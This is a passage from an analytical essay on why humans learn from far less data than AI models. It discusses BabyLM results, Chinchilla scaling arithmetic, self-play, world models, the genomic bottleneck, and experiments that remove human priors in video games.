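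People repeat things too. Gwern remarks that children will watch the same video hundreds of times. BabyLM's organizers at first allowed unlimited repetition because people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the organizers never justified this assumption. The organizers have since limited total exposure, counting repeats, to ten times the permitted number of words. They explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) that dozens or hundreds of passes over the same text would be implausible for a child.

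Simulated practice makes an even larger difference. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from the equivalent of about 18 years of human games and then about 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. Byrnes thinks the games against itself should count, even though they took no human effort. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and had simulated the rest of its 40 million, he would still care about the 40 million.

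Byrnes also points out that a person playing chess in her head pays little attention to her surroundings. Her imagined games replace sensory input, so they add nothing to the lifetime totals above. Another commenter wondered whether people unconsciously run many fast simulations, which would raise the human total, but Byrnes found this implausible.

Human players also benefit from other people's practice. Gwern suggests comparing AlphaZero's games with all the games professionals have played throughout history, and thinks the network then looks roughly as efficient as people. The comparison has some merit, because modern players start with openings that earlier generations worked out. But they learn those openings from books and teachers in a very condensed form, and people are good at learning from summaries.

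Whether to include simulated practice in the total depends on the purpose. A company whose robots damage themselves when they fall mainly wants to reduce real practice, and it can treat simulation as a computing cost. Someone who wants to know how much a learner learns from each game has to count simulated games too.

### Total and marginal data

One reply to Patel is that evolution had already given the human brain much of what a model has to get from pretraining. Patel doubts this, partly because the genome is so small, and argues that it would not explain the whole gap anyway. He points to marginal data, the extra data an already trained or educated learner needs to acquire one more skill. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas AIs do, even after pretraining. He also says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote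 control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended tasks.

In-context learning seems to contradict him. A model can often pick up a new notation from one example, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as the human baseline. When somebody on LessWrong repeated Patel's claim about professors, another reader replied that they had seen no research supporting it.

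That objection is fair. Patel cites how many experts AI companies hire and how much practice they give their models, which shows how much data developers use but not how much the models need. A company that will sell a skill to millions of customers has good reason to keep improving it long after the model is competent. Patel cites no direct test, which would give models and educated people the same manual and exercises for a new programming language and count how many exercises each needed to reach a given standard.

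Patel may still be right about lasting skills. His examples of heavy data use all concern training that changes a model's weights, and what a model learns from its input is normally lost by the next session. So a model may need little extra data to do something new within a session, but a great deal to retain the ability.

Learning from a few examples may also require a lot of earlier data. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by putting instructions in their input, but found that training on 100 million words or fewer was not enough for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the circuits responsible for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 12 to 25 times the language that Patel's adult has encountered. Needing few examples for a new task therefore doesn't offset a model's large total, since the earlier data is part of why it needs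 so few.

### Whether size explains the gap

Larger networks usually learn more from each piece of text. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large, so perhaps a model of that size would need as little data as a person does.

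A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, makes it possible to check. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the researchers trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from the results of training several hundred models.

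Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A compute-optimal model is one that divides a fixed budget of operations between N and D so as to get the lowest loss. If its developers made it 1% larger and gave it 1% less data, the cost would hardly change. At the best division, such a small trade neither raises nor lowers the loss, which means that

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now suppose the model could have unlimited parameters. The parameter term would vanish, so the data term could grow to the size of both without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that would then be enough,

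B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, close to the factor of 10 that Patel gives. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their results too much and that their fitting program had stopped too soon. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the factor to about 7.1. Unlimited size would narrow a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000- or 7,000-fold. Making the model 20 times as large, to match the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only 4.5 with the original values or 4.1 with the corrected ones.

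Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result holds for the constants anyone has fitted here, but not in general. If α and β were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 1,024. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. But that advice depends on the ratio of α to β, whereas the reduction in data also depends on the size of β.

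The calculation also applies only to compute-optimal models. Developers often train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 170 times, since most of the model's avoidable loss comes from its small size. Self-driving cars may be similarly limited by size. According to the LessWrong post, the computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. If driving follows a law of the same form, size could explain much more of the gap between the car and the teenager than of the gap in language.

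### Extrapolating to brains

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their Chinchilla model used about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens has one token for every 500,000 synapses, a ratio far outside the range they tested.

The formula is least reliable for models with very little data for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted badly only for the five training runs with the least data per parameter (below 0.4 tokens), and they excluded those runs from their estimates. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar computing budgets, so a huge model with very little data may do even worse than the formula predicts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions also get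 worse when extrapolated to larger computing budgets.

Researchers at Meta have proposed a replacement. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla formula's errors are largest where size and data are most out of balance, because it treats their effects as independent. Their version adds an exponent, k, that connects the two:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On the largest runs in one of their tests, this cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. The condition for a compute-optimal model and the expression for the saving stay the same. But fitting the new formula changes α and β, so the saving could be higher or lower than 7 or 8.

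A more basic problem is that the formula compares data at equal loss, and people and frontier models don't have equal loss. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems better than people at predicting the next token. A person who has met 200 million words predicts text less well than a frontier model, and a model could match that person without training on trillions of tokens. People are much more intelligent than GPT-2 in other respects, but loss doesn't measure those. Patel's conclusion that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether" therefore goes beyond what the formula can show. The formula does support his narrower point that making today's models bigger and training them in the usual way would not reduce the data they need to a human level.

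Changing the training can save data as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. The researchers repeated the text, made the models larger, combined several models trained separately, and used stronger regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. They estimate that with 200 million tokens, the same amount as Patel's adult, these methods would eventually match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much. In a separate test on mathematical text, they cut the data needed by a factor of 17.5. These gains are useful but small compared with the 50,000-fold gap.

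### World models, active learning and cheap data

The LessWrong post attributes part of the gap to language models lacking a learned world model they can practice with. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict what will follow each action. It can then try out imagined actions and learn from the predicted results, so it needs less real experience.

EfficientZero V2 learned old Atari video games from about two hours of play on each. Before it acts, it picks a few possible moves and simulates their outcomes, running more simulations of the moves that look best. It also revisits past games with its improved model to learn more from them. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline and its mean was 2.43 times, but the mean is misleading because a few huge wins raise it. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of 26 games. On Private Eye, which gives few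 rewards and requires long exploration, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions in sequence, without playing the real game. It trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practiced within that model. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of those hours included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements. It did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data, though 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work.

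These programs show that a machine can learn some tasks from as little real experience as a person needs, at least in a small world with fixed rules. Byrnes's way of counting would still include their imagined practice. Nobody has yet built a world model general enough to provide such practice for everything a language model does. Waymo already trains its cars in a learned simulator, so the lack of one can't explain why driving takes so much data.

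People can also choose what to learn. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a person can look for the information she lacks and get feedback on her own mistakes, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing this way could save an enormous amount of data. Gwern doubts that it does so for children, because they often explore a new game almost at random.

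The evidence from small models is mixed. In BabyLM's 2025 contest, some entrants used a larger model to correct or score their own model's writing, but Charpentier and colleagues found that this was not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. Manually ordering the text by difficulty didn't consistently help either. But Bazin and colleagues report substantial effects from methods that select material based on how difficult it is for the model. One prize-winning model was trained most on the words it predicted poorly.

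The post's last explanation is that text has been cheap, so developers have usually gained more by adding text than by getting more out of each page. The data savings in *Pre-training under infinite compute* support this, since they came from fairly simple changes. But if cheap data were the main cause, people who try to use less of it should be able to close most of the gap.

### Training on a child's share of data

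In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) invited entrants to train models on under 10 million or under 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. At that rate, a child would hear 10 million words by the age of one and 100 million by the age of ten.

The small models come fairly close to people on ordinary grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual adults. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models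 did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on far more text. So most of the text in a frontier corpus seems unnecessary for learning this kind of grammar.

The models do much worse on rarer constructions, including some that linguists have used to argue that children are born with knowledge of grammar. Models hardly did better than chance at forming questions correctly, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. By about age five, children process syntax much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models need more data than people get to produce consistently good grammar. They add that this doesn't prove children have inborn grammar, since a different kind of model might succeed without it.

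The latest results show the same unevenness. In September 2026, a model developed by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University, had the highest overall score in the 10-million-word contest, with 42.25 against 41.80 for the best model from any other team. Yang and colleagues found that ten of the leading entries scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. These scores are little help in measuring the gap with people, because a one-year-old could not answer those questions either.

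Text also leaves out most of what a child experiences. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of video and speech from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. They tested whether the models could match words and sentences to pictures, a task where guessing would score 50%. Two kinds of model scored 53.6% and 50.5%. The same kinds scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar amount of data from captioned photographs.

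A caption describes its photograph, but people talking near a child often mention things that are out of sight. To test whether this explained the difference, Lin and colleagues gave wrong captions to a growing share of the photographs. The better model's score fell steadily from 66.5% to 48.8%. Learning from pictures and words together also improved the models' language little or not at all, which fits the evidence from blind people that sight isn't essential for learning to speak and reason.

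Children learn to talk from the kind of input on which these models failed, so the experiment is better evidence of a difference in learning than any ratio of tokens. But the amount of input doesn't match a child's experience. The 863 hours of recordings came from 31 different children and add up to only about ten weeks at 12 waking hours a day. The models also couldn't use some of the cues that help a child, such as an adult looking or pointing at a dog while saying "dog". Lin and colleagues suggest that future models will have to learn from such cues.

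## How much evolution could have built into the human brain

A baby is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model usually starts training with random parameters. Some people therefore think it is unfair to compare a child's 200 million words with a model's trillions of tokens. They see evolution as our pretraining, and a lifetime's data as only the last and smallest part of what made us intelligent.

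The strongest form of this claim requires only that selection over many generations tuned how children learn, so that they attend to the right things and waste little time on hypotheses that are false in our world. They need not inherit any knowledge of dogs or verbs. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) argues that evolution gives children the ability to acquire a language, and that they consider only the kinds of language people speak. A model that has to discover from text what languages are like will need more text, even if it learns just as well from each page.

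Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, drew a similar comparison in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point that already includes a lot of knowledge and intelligence. To show what real evolution can do, he gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes.

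### Innate behavior

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behavior is innate. He starts with a system that researchers trained on more than 10 million questions about pictures, each paired with its answer. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many answers. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have some powerful way of learning from experience without being given the answers.

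Zador doubts this is the whole explanation, because many animals have even less time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

He also explains why selection would favor innate skill. Suppose that the young of one species perform at 98% of the adult level from birth, while those of a competitor start at 50% and need a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. Selection favors learning if it leads to a higher adult level, or if the surroundings change faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees,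 but it has to learn where the local groves are.

By the same reasoning, our long and helpless childhood suggests that people gain a great deal from learning, which is why Zador calls humans an outlier. Zebras and spiders show that evolution can build in complicated skills, but they are weak evidence that it built in much of what an adult human knows. Face perception is a better example of an innate ability in people. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, though they still have to learn whose face is whose, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

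### What fits in a genome

Patel's main reply, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained brain. DNA has four bases, so each of the genome's three billion base pairs takes two bits to specify, for a total of 750 megabytes. Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which is right if each base is stored as a one-byte letter, but the smaller figure strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his estimate for the frontier, takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than 13,000 times as much as the genome.

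The brain's wiring would need even more space. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11) bits, or about 37, so a full list would take

37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is. Only very small nervous systems escape the problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all their possible connections has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits.

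Much of our genome also isn't specific to the brain. Patel notes that only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, which would be 7.5 to 15 megabytes, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that a large part of the genome goes towards having a working cell at all, which is why we share so many genes with yeast. When Patel asked how many bases it takes to specify the brain's innate circuits, Marblestone said he didn't know. A genome's total size is a poor guide to that number, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

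The upper limit of 750 megabytes rules out one version of the claim, that evolution set the brain's connections one by one, as pretraining sets a model's parameters. Any detail in the wiring that doesn't follow from the genome's rules must come from experience or chance.

But the limit on how much detail a genome can store does not limit how much the inheritance helps. In one of Zador's examples, a short rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbors specifies a grid of any size. Another of his examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. That instruction is just as short, but following it requires a search, and a learner that searches by playing will need a great many games. A genome could contain both kinds of instruction. It could specify the brain's layout, the rules by which experience changes connections, the ages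 at which different regions mature, and the signals that count as reward.

Small instructions like these can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. An engineer can describe the layout of a convolutional network in a few lines of code, and with that layout the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of a picture. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) accordingly treats the genome as compressed code for both our innate expectations and our means of learning.

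### Building a network from a small genome

Everything a brain inherits has to pass through a much smaller genome, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck." *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a study Zador took part in, tested how much skill can survive this compression.

The researchers used two networks. The larger one represents the brain and does a task, such as reading handwritten digits. The smaller one represents the genome. It takes labels identifying two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons builds the entire large network. Because the small network has far fewer parameters than the large one has connections, it can't store each connection separately and has to rely on rules.

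Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the large network briefly on its task, then train the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it can. They rebuild the large network from the small one and start again, repeating the cycle 500 times for the digits. They want a genome G for which

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

is as low as possible. E₀(G) is the large network's error when it is newly built and has not yet practised, H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ determines how much size matters. In practice they chose a size and then reduced the error.

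| Task | Compression | Correct before any practice | Correct after ordinary training, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A small genome can encode a great deal of skill. In the video game BeamRider, a network rebuilt from a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself played almost perfectly in its first games.

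Whether it can also produce a better learner is less clear. On the photographs, the rebuilt networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than a network that had reached that level by training. A genome made for digits slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. But a genome made for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, the same saving as copying every connection from the trained network. Midler and Vazquez (2026) did find faster learning in a different kind of simulated evolution, where offspring do not inherit learned connections.

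The small size of a genome may sometimes help. A simulated cheetah that learned to run by ordinary training often tumbled on its head or slid on its back instead, which earned about as much reward as running. With a network rebuilt after 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran normally from the start. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, this network also adapted much faster than an uncompressed copy of a trained network, which first had to unlearn these ways of moving.

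Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biologically unrealistic, because the small network copies what the large one has learned, much as if a child inherited the piano skills her mother had learned. They argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution, and compare it to the Baldwin effect. The brain would also need about 170 times more compression than their BeamRider network. They expect larger networks to compress further, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) gives them some support, as it found no loss of performance on two further tasks, but nobody has come close to the compression a brain requires.

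### Inherited rewards

Marblestone suspects that the most important things the genome encodes for learning are reward and loss functions, which define what counts as success. Language models spend most of their training on one simple goal, predicting the next token. He thinks evolution may have produced many goals for different parts of the brain, and that these goals switch on at different ages and together work like a curriculum.

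He relies on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little built-in knowledge. A steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate responses and some crude senses of its own. If something small and dark runs towards you, the steering subsystem makes you flinch. Part of the amygdala learns to predict flinches from whatever the cortex is representing. The thought of a spider often comes just before a flinch, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm.

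Things that no ancestor encountered can thus trigger an inherited response. Marblestone gives the example of his fear of annoying Yann LeCun by misdescribing LeCun's theories on a podcast. Natural selection could make people afraid of angering important members of the tribe, and learning connects that fear to new situations such as podcasts. This would also help explain how a small genome could build so much into the brain. As Patel remarks, a reward function can be a single line of Python, and a thousand such lines take up very little space.

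The evidence for this theory is indirect. Researchers who have catalogued cell types, especially in the mouse brain, find many more kinds in the steering regions than in the cortex. Marblestone attributes this to innate circuits needing cells with distinctive surface molecules so that the right ones connect, whereas the cortex repeats one general design. But he says nobody knows how all these cells connect or exactly what they do, and many of them may regulate things like hunger and body temperature without helping to train the cortex.

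Experiments with machines show that rewards can matter a great deal. DeepMind's Agent57, which gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 old Atari games. Earlier programs had hardly scored on some of these games because points were too rare for them to learn what to do. Agent57 still needed far more play than a person does, so better rewards did not make it learn like a human.

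### Rival ways to match evolution with AI

When Patel raised the size of the genome, Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms and not the equivalent of a model's weights. He added that pretraining separately gives a model knowledge and develops circuits that let it learn from its input. On the strongest version of the claim about evolution, only the circuits correspond to what humans inherit. If all of pretraining corresponded to evolution, a fair comparison would leave out the pretraining text. A child has to learn in her own lifetime that Paris is in France, however, so leaving out all that text would omit a kind of data for the model that is counted for the child.

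Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code that engineers write to define and train a model. Like Dupoux and colleagues, he compares lifetime learning to training, so all of the model's training text counts as its equivalent of one person's lifetime experience. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work, and neither is measured in tokens.

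Byrnes mainly wanted to predict how people would build human-level AI, and he gave a practical reason to expect them to design its learning algorithm themselves. The rules for recognising a truck are very complicated but quick to run, so it makes sense to let training find them. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run, so trying millions of them automatically is a bad idea. In an update, he acknowledged that one could call the trained GPT-3 a learning algorithm and that an automated search had produced it, though he didn't think it was the right kind. This exception has become more important, because when a model today works out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its input, it uses a procedure that no engineer wrote.

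If evolution mainly supplied rewards, as Marblestone's theory proposes, the comparison needs a different correction. Token counts measure how much material each learner went through, but not how well its goals guided it. A fair test would give both learners equally informative rewards. If a machine did badly before that change and well after it, the earlier failure would have come from a poor goal rather than a poor learning algorithm.

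The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), argue that training a language model is a kind of evolution and that we should stop calling it learning. They are replying to people who think language models refute Chomsky's view that children are born with a universal grammar. They cite a ChatGPT estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text. If training is a kind of evolution, a model's success doesn't show that a child could learn grammar without inheriting any of it.

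They think a fair comparison with a child starts after the model has been trained. They propose teaching it a language that was absent from its training data. If they are right, the model should learn a new human language from relatively little text, but have as much trouble as we do with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar.

This is a good experiment, but the argument behind it has problems. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and selection in a population, whereas training is guided and usually changes a single network. They also call the network's architecture a "digital genome". Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so if the architecture is the genome, training looks like what happens to an individual after conception. Byrnes uses the same mapping, and under it all the training text counts in the comparison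 again.

| Evolution corresponds to | A human lifetime corresponds to | Model data to compare with a lifetime's |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Later training and prompts | Everything after pretraining |
| Engineers' work on architecture and training code | All of training | All training data |
| The choice of rewards | Training with those rewards | All training data, with equally informative rewards |
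| All of training | Learning by the finished model | Only what the finished model needs to learn something new |

Zador's position seems the most accurate for a network that starts from random parameters. He suggests that its training could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning", because it has to serve as both evolution and learning. A model's training text therefore replaces some of what we inherit and some of what we learn, with no obvious way to divide it between the two.

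### Whether evolution's data can be counted in tokens

To add evolution's contribution to a child's 200 million words, we need to express that contribution as a number. A toddler who recognises dogs after meeting two inherits nothing that her ancestors saw, though people sometimes say she has already seen millions of dogs through their eyes. Apart from random mutation, natural selection changes a population's genes only because some animals leave more offspring than others. If an animal can have anywhere from 0 to 15 young, four bits are enough to record how many it had, however long it lived and whatever it learned.

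In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on whether AI's abilities might suddenly jump, the AI researcher Quintin Pope writes that in each generation people learn throughout their lives, pass on part of what they learn through culture, and die, while differences in reproduction slightly alter the mix of genes. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which adds up to more than a billion updates per person in 20 years. Almost none of what those updates encode enters the genes. Children do learn from earlier generations through speech, lessons and books, but their lifetime total already includes the updates from that learning.

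Attempts to measure evolution's experience in tokens give very different answers. Zador writes that evolution draws on the life experiences of quadrillions of individuals. If a quadrillion animals each had a million tokens of experience, the total would be 10^21 tokens, ten million times the training data of a model trained on 100 trillion. By that count, people would use data far less efficiently than any machine.

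One could instead start from how much the genome can store. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel calculated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has about 0.07 bits of storage for each of the 15 trillion tokens it read. At that rate, the genome's six billion bits correspond to about 86 billion tokens. Even with these added to her total, the child has less than 1% as much data as the model. The two conversions differ by a factor of more than ten billion.

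Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The larger total includes experiences that left no trace in anyone's genes. The smaller one treats a bit of DNA as equal to a bit in a model's weights, although a gene that affects how every synapse in the cortex changes has far more effect than the strength of one connection. Relevance is also a problem for both, because selection acted on teeth and immune systems as well as brains, and no ancestor was selected for driving or writing software, while a model's pretraining text includes driving manuals and many programs.

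It makes more sense to ask how much inheritance reduces the learning needed for a particular task. Shuvaev and colleagues could measure this for recognizing house numbers because they trained the same large network with and without its genome. Nobody can raise a child without her genetic inheritance, so we have to estimate the reduction for people in other ways.

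## Experiments that remove priors from people or give them to machines

If people learn a task quickly because of knowledge they already have, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge stops being useful, and machines should learn faster when given similar knowledge. Researchers can't remove what a person has inherited, but they can disguise a task so that her expectations no longer help. They can give a machine useful expectations by writing them into a program or by first training a network on other material.

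Almost everyone agrees that priors help, so the size of the effect matters more than its direction. If people without their usual priors learned as slowly as machines, priors would account for the whole difference in speed. If they still learned much faster, they would have either a better way of learning or other priors that the experiment did not remove.

### Disguising a video game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. The players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could. Each version had 120 players, and nobody played more than one.

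The researchers first hid what things were by replacing the key, the door and the dangers with plain colored blocks. Nearly everyone had fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first when they saw blocks. When the researchers instead made the dangers look like coins and ice cream, and the ladders look like fire, people took even longer, 6.1 minutes on average.

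Even a plain block stands out from its background and so seems worth investigating. To remove this clue, the researchers filled every space on the platforms with colored blocks, most of which did nothing. In another version, they hid affordances, the actions an object visibly allows, such as climbing a ladder, by filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. Players could still learn to recognise ladders after seeing one, so in a further version the researchers gave every ladder and platform its own texture.

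| What players had to do without | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meanings | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Affordances | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Affordances and similarity | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Meanings and distinct objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All four | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, mattered less. People then took about three minutes, about as long as they took when the researchers reversed the arrow keys. In this game, knowing where to look helped people more than knowing which way things fall.

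Without any of the four visual cues, players took about 11 times as long and moved almost at random. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up even though the researchers more than doubled the pay.

The disguised versions might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program on them, using a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for it. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, whose one relevant prior, a built-in bias toward repeated patterns, was no longer useful.

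A small preliminary game allows a rough comparison of how many key inputs people and the program needed. People finished it in about 3,000 and the program in about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When new textures hid meanings and affordances, people needed 6,500 inputs and the program about as many as before, which was still some 600 times as many as people. If hiding all four cues had slowed people 11-fold, as in the larger game, the program would still have needed more than 100 times as many inputs. The players also knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. The experiment left these priors in place, and they may explain part of the remaining difference.

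The experiment cannot separate inherited priors from those people learn in childhood, because its players had years of experience. People have to learn that keys open doors, but an expectation that objects are distinct things is a better candidate for inheritance, since infants have a primitive version of it at two months. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors infants acquire earliest were the ones whose loss slowed players most. This would make sense if evolution had provided the most useful priors first, or if children learned the most useful things first.

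Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden elsewhere.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They built a program, EMPA, whose assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals are modelled on those psychologists attribute to young children.

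EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It then has to work out the rules of the game, which it does by comparing candidate sets of rules:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate set of rules, s is everything that has happened on the screen, and a is what the player did. A candidate gains probability if it predicted what happened. EMPA gives every candidate the same initial probability, p(θ), so its head start comes entirely from which candidates it considers. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 10^37 candidates, but in all of them objects of the same kind follow the same rules, objects affect each other only by touching, and a player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind falls to zero.

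The program also explores deliberately, planning ways to bring together two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, because those contacts are the most informative. To win, it simulates the game under the most probable rules and rewards intermediate steps, such as moving closer to a key.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, such as pushing boxes into holes to clear a path. Everyone saw plain colored blocks, so the players had already lost the meanings that helped people in Dubey's original game. The researchers scored each player by

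κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, scored less than a hundredth of the human score on 67 games, and less than a thousandth on 45 of those.

These numbers are not a fair test of deep learning, and Tsividis and colleagues say they don't intend them as one. DDQN starts with no background knowledge, and such a program is still moving at random during the first 1,000 actions, within which people usually finished. EMPA, by contrast, searched for rules in the same description language that the designers had used to write the games. The comparison shows that the right assumptions help in these games, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. It doesn't rule out that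 a network could learn those assumptions, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that one can.

EMPA, too, needed deliberate exploration as well as prior knowledge of which rules were possible. When the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves, EMPA failed many of the games. They leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

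### Simulating evolution

EMPA's priors came from programmers who knew what kind of games it would play. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried to produce useful priors by selection. They started with a population of small networks, trained each one briefly and then measured its performance. The three best became parents. Each offspring received a parent's connection strengths from before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favored networks that learned well.

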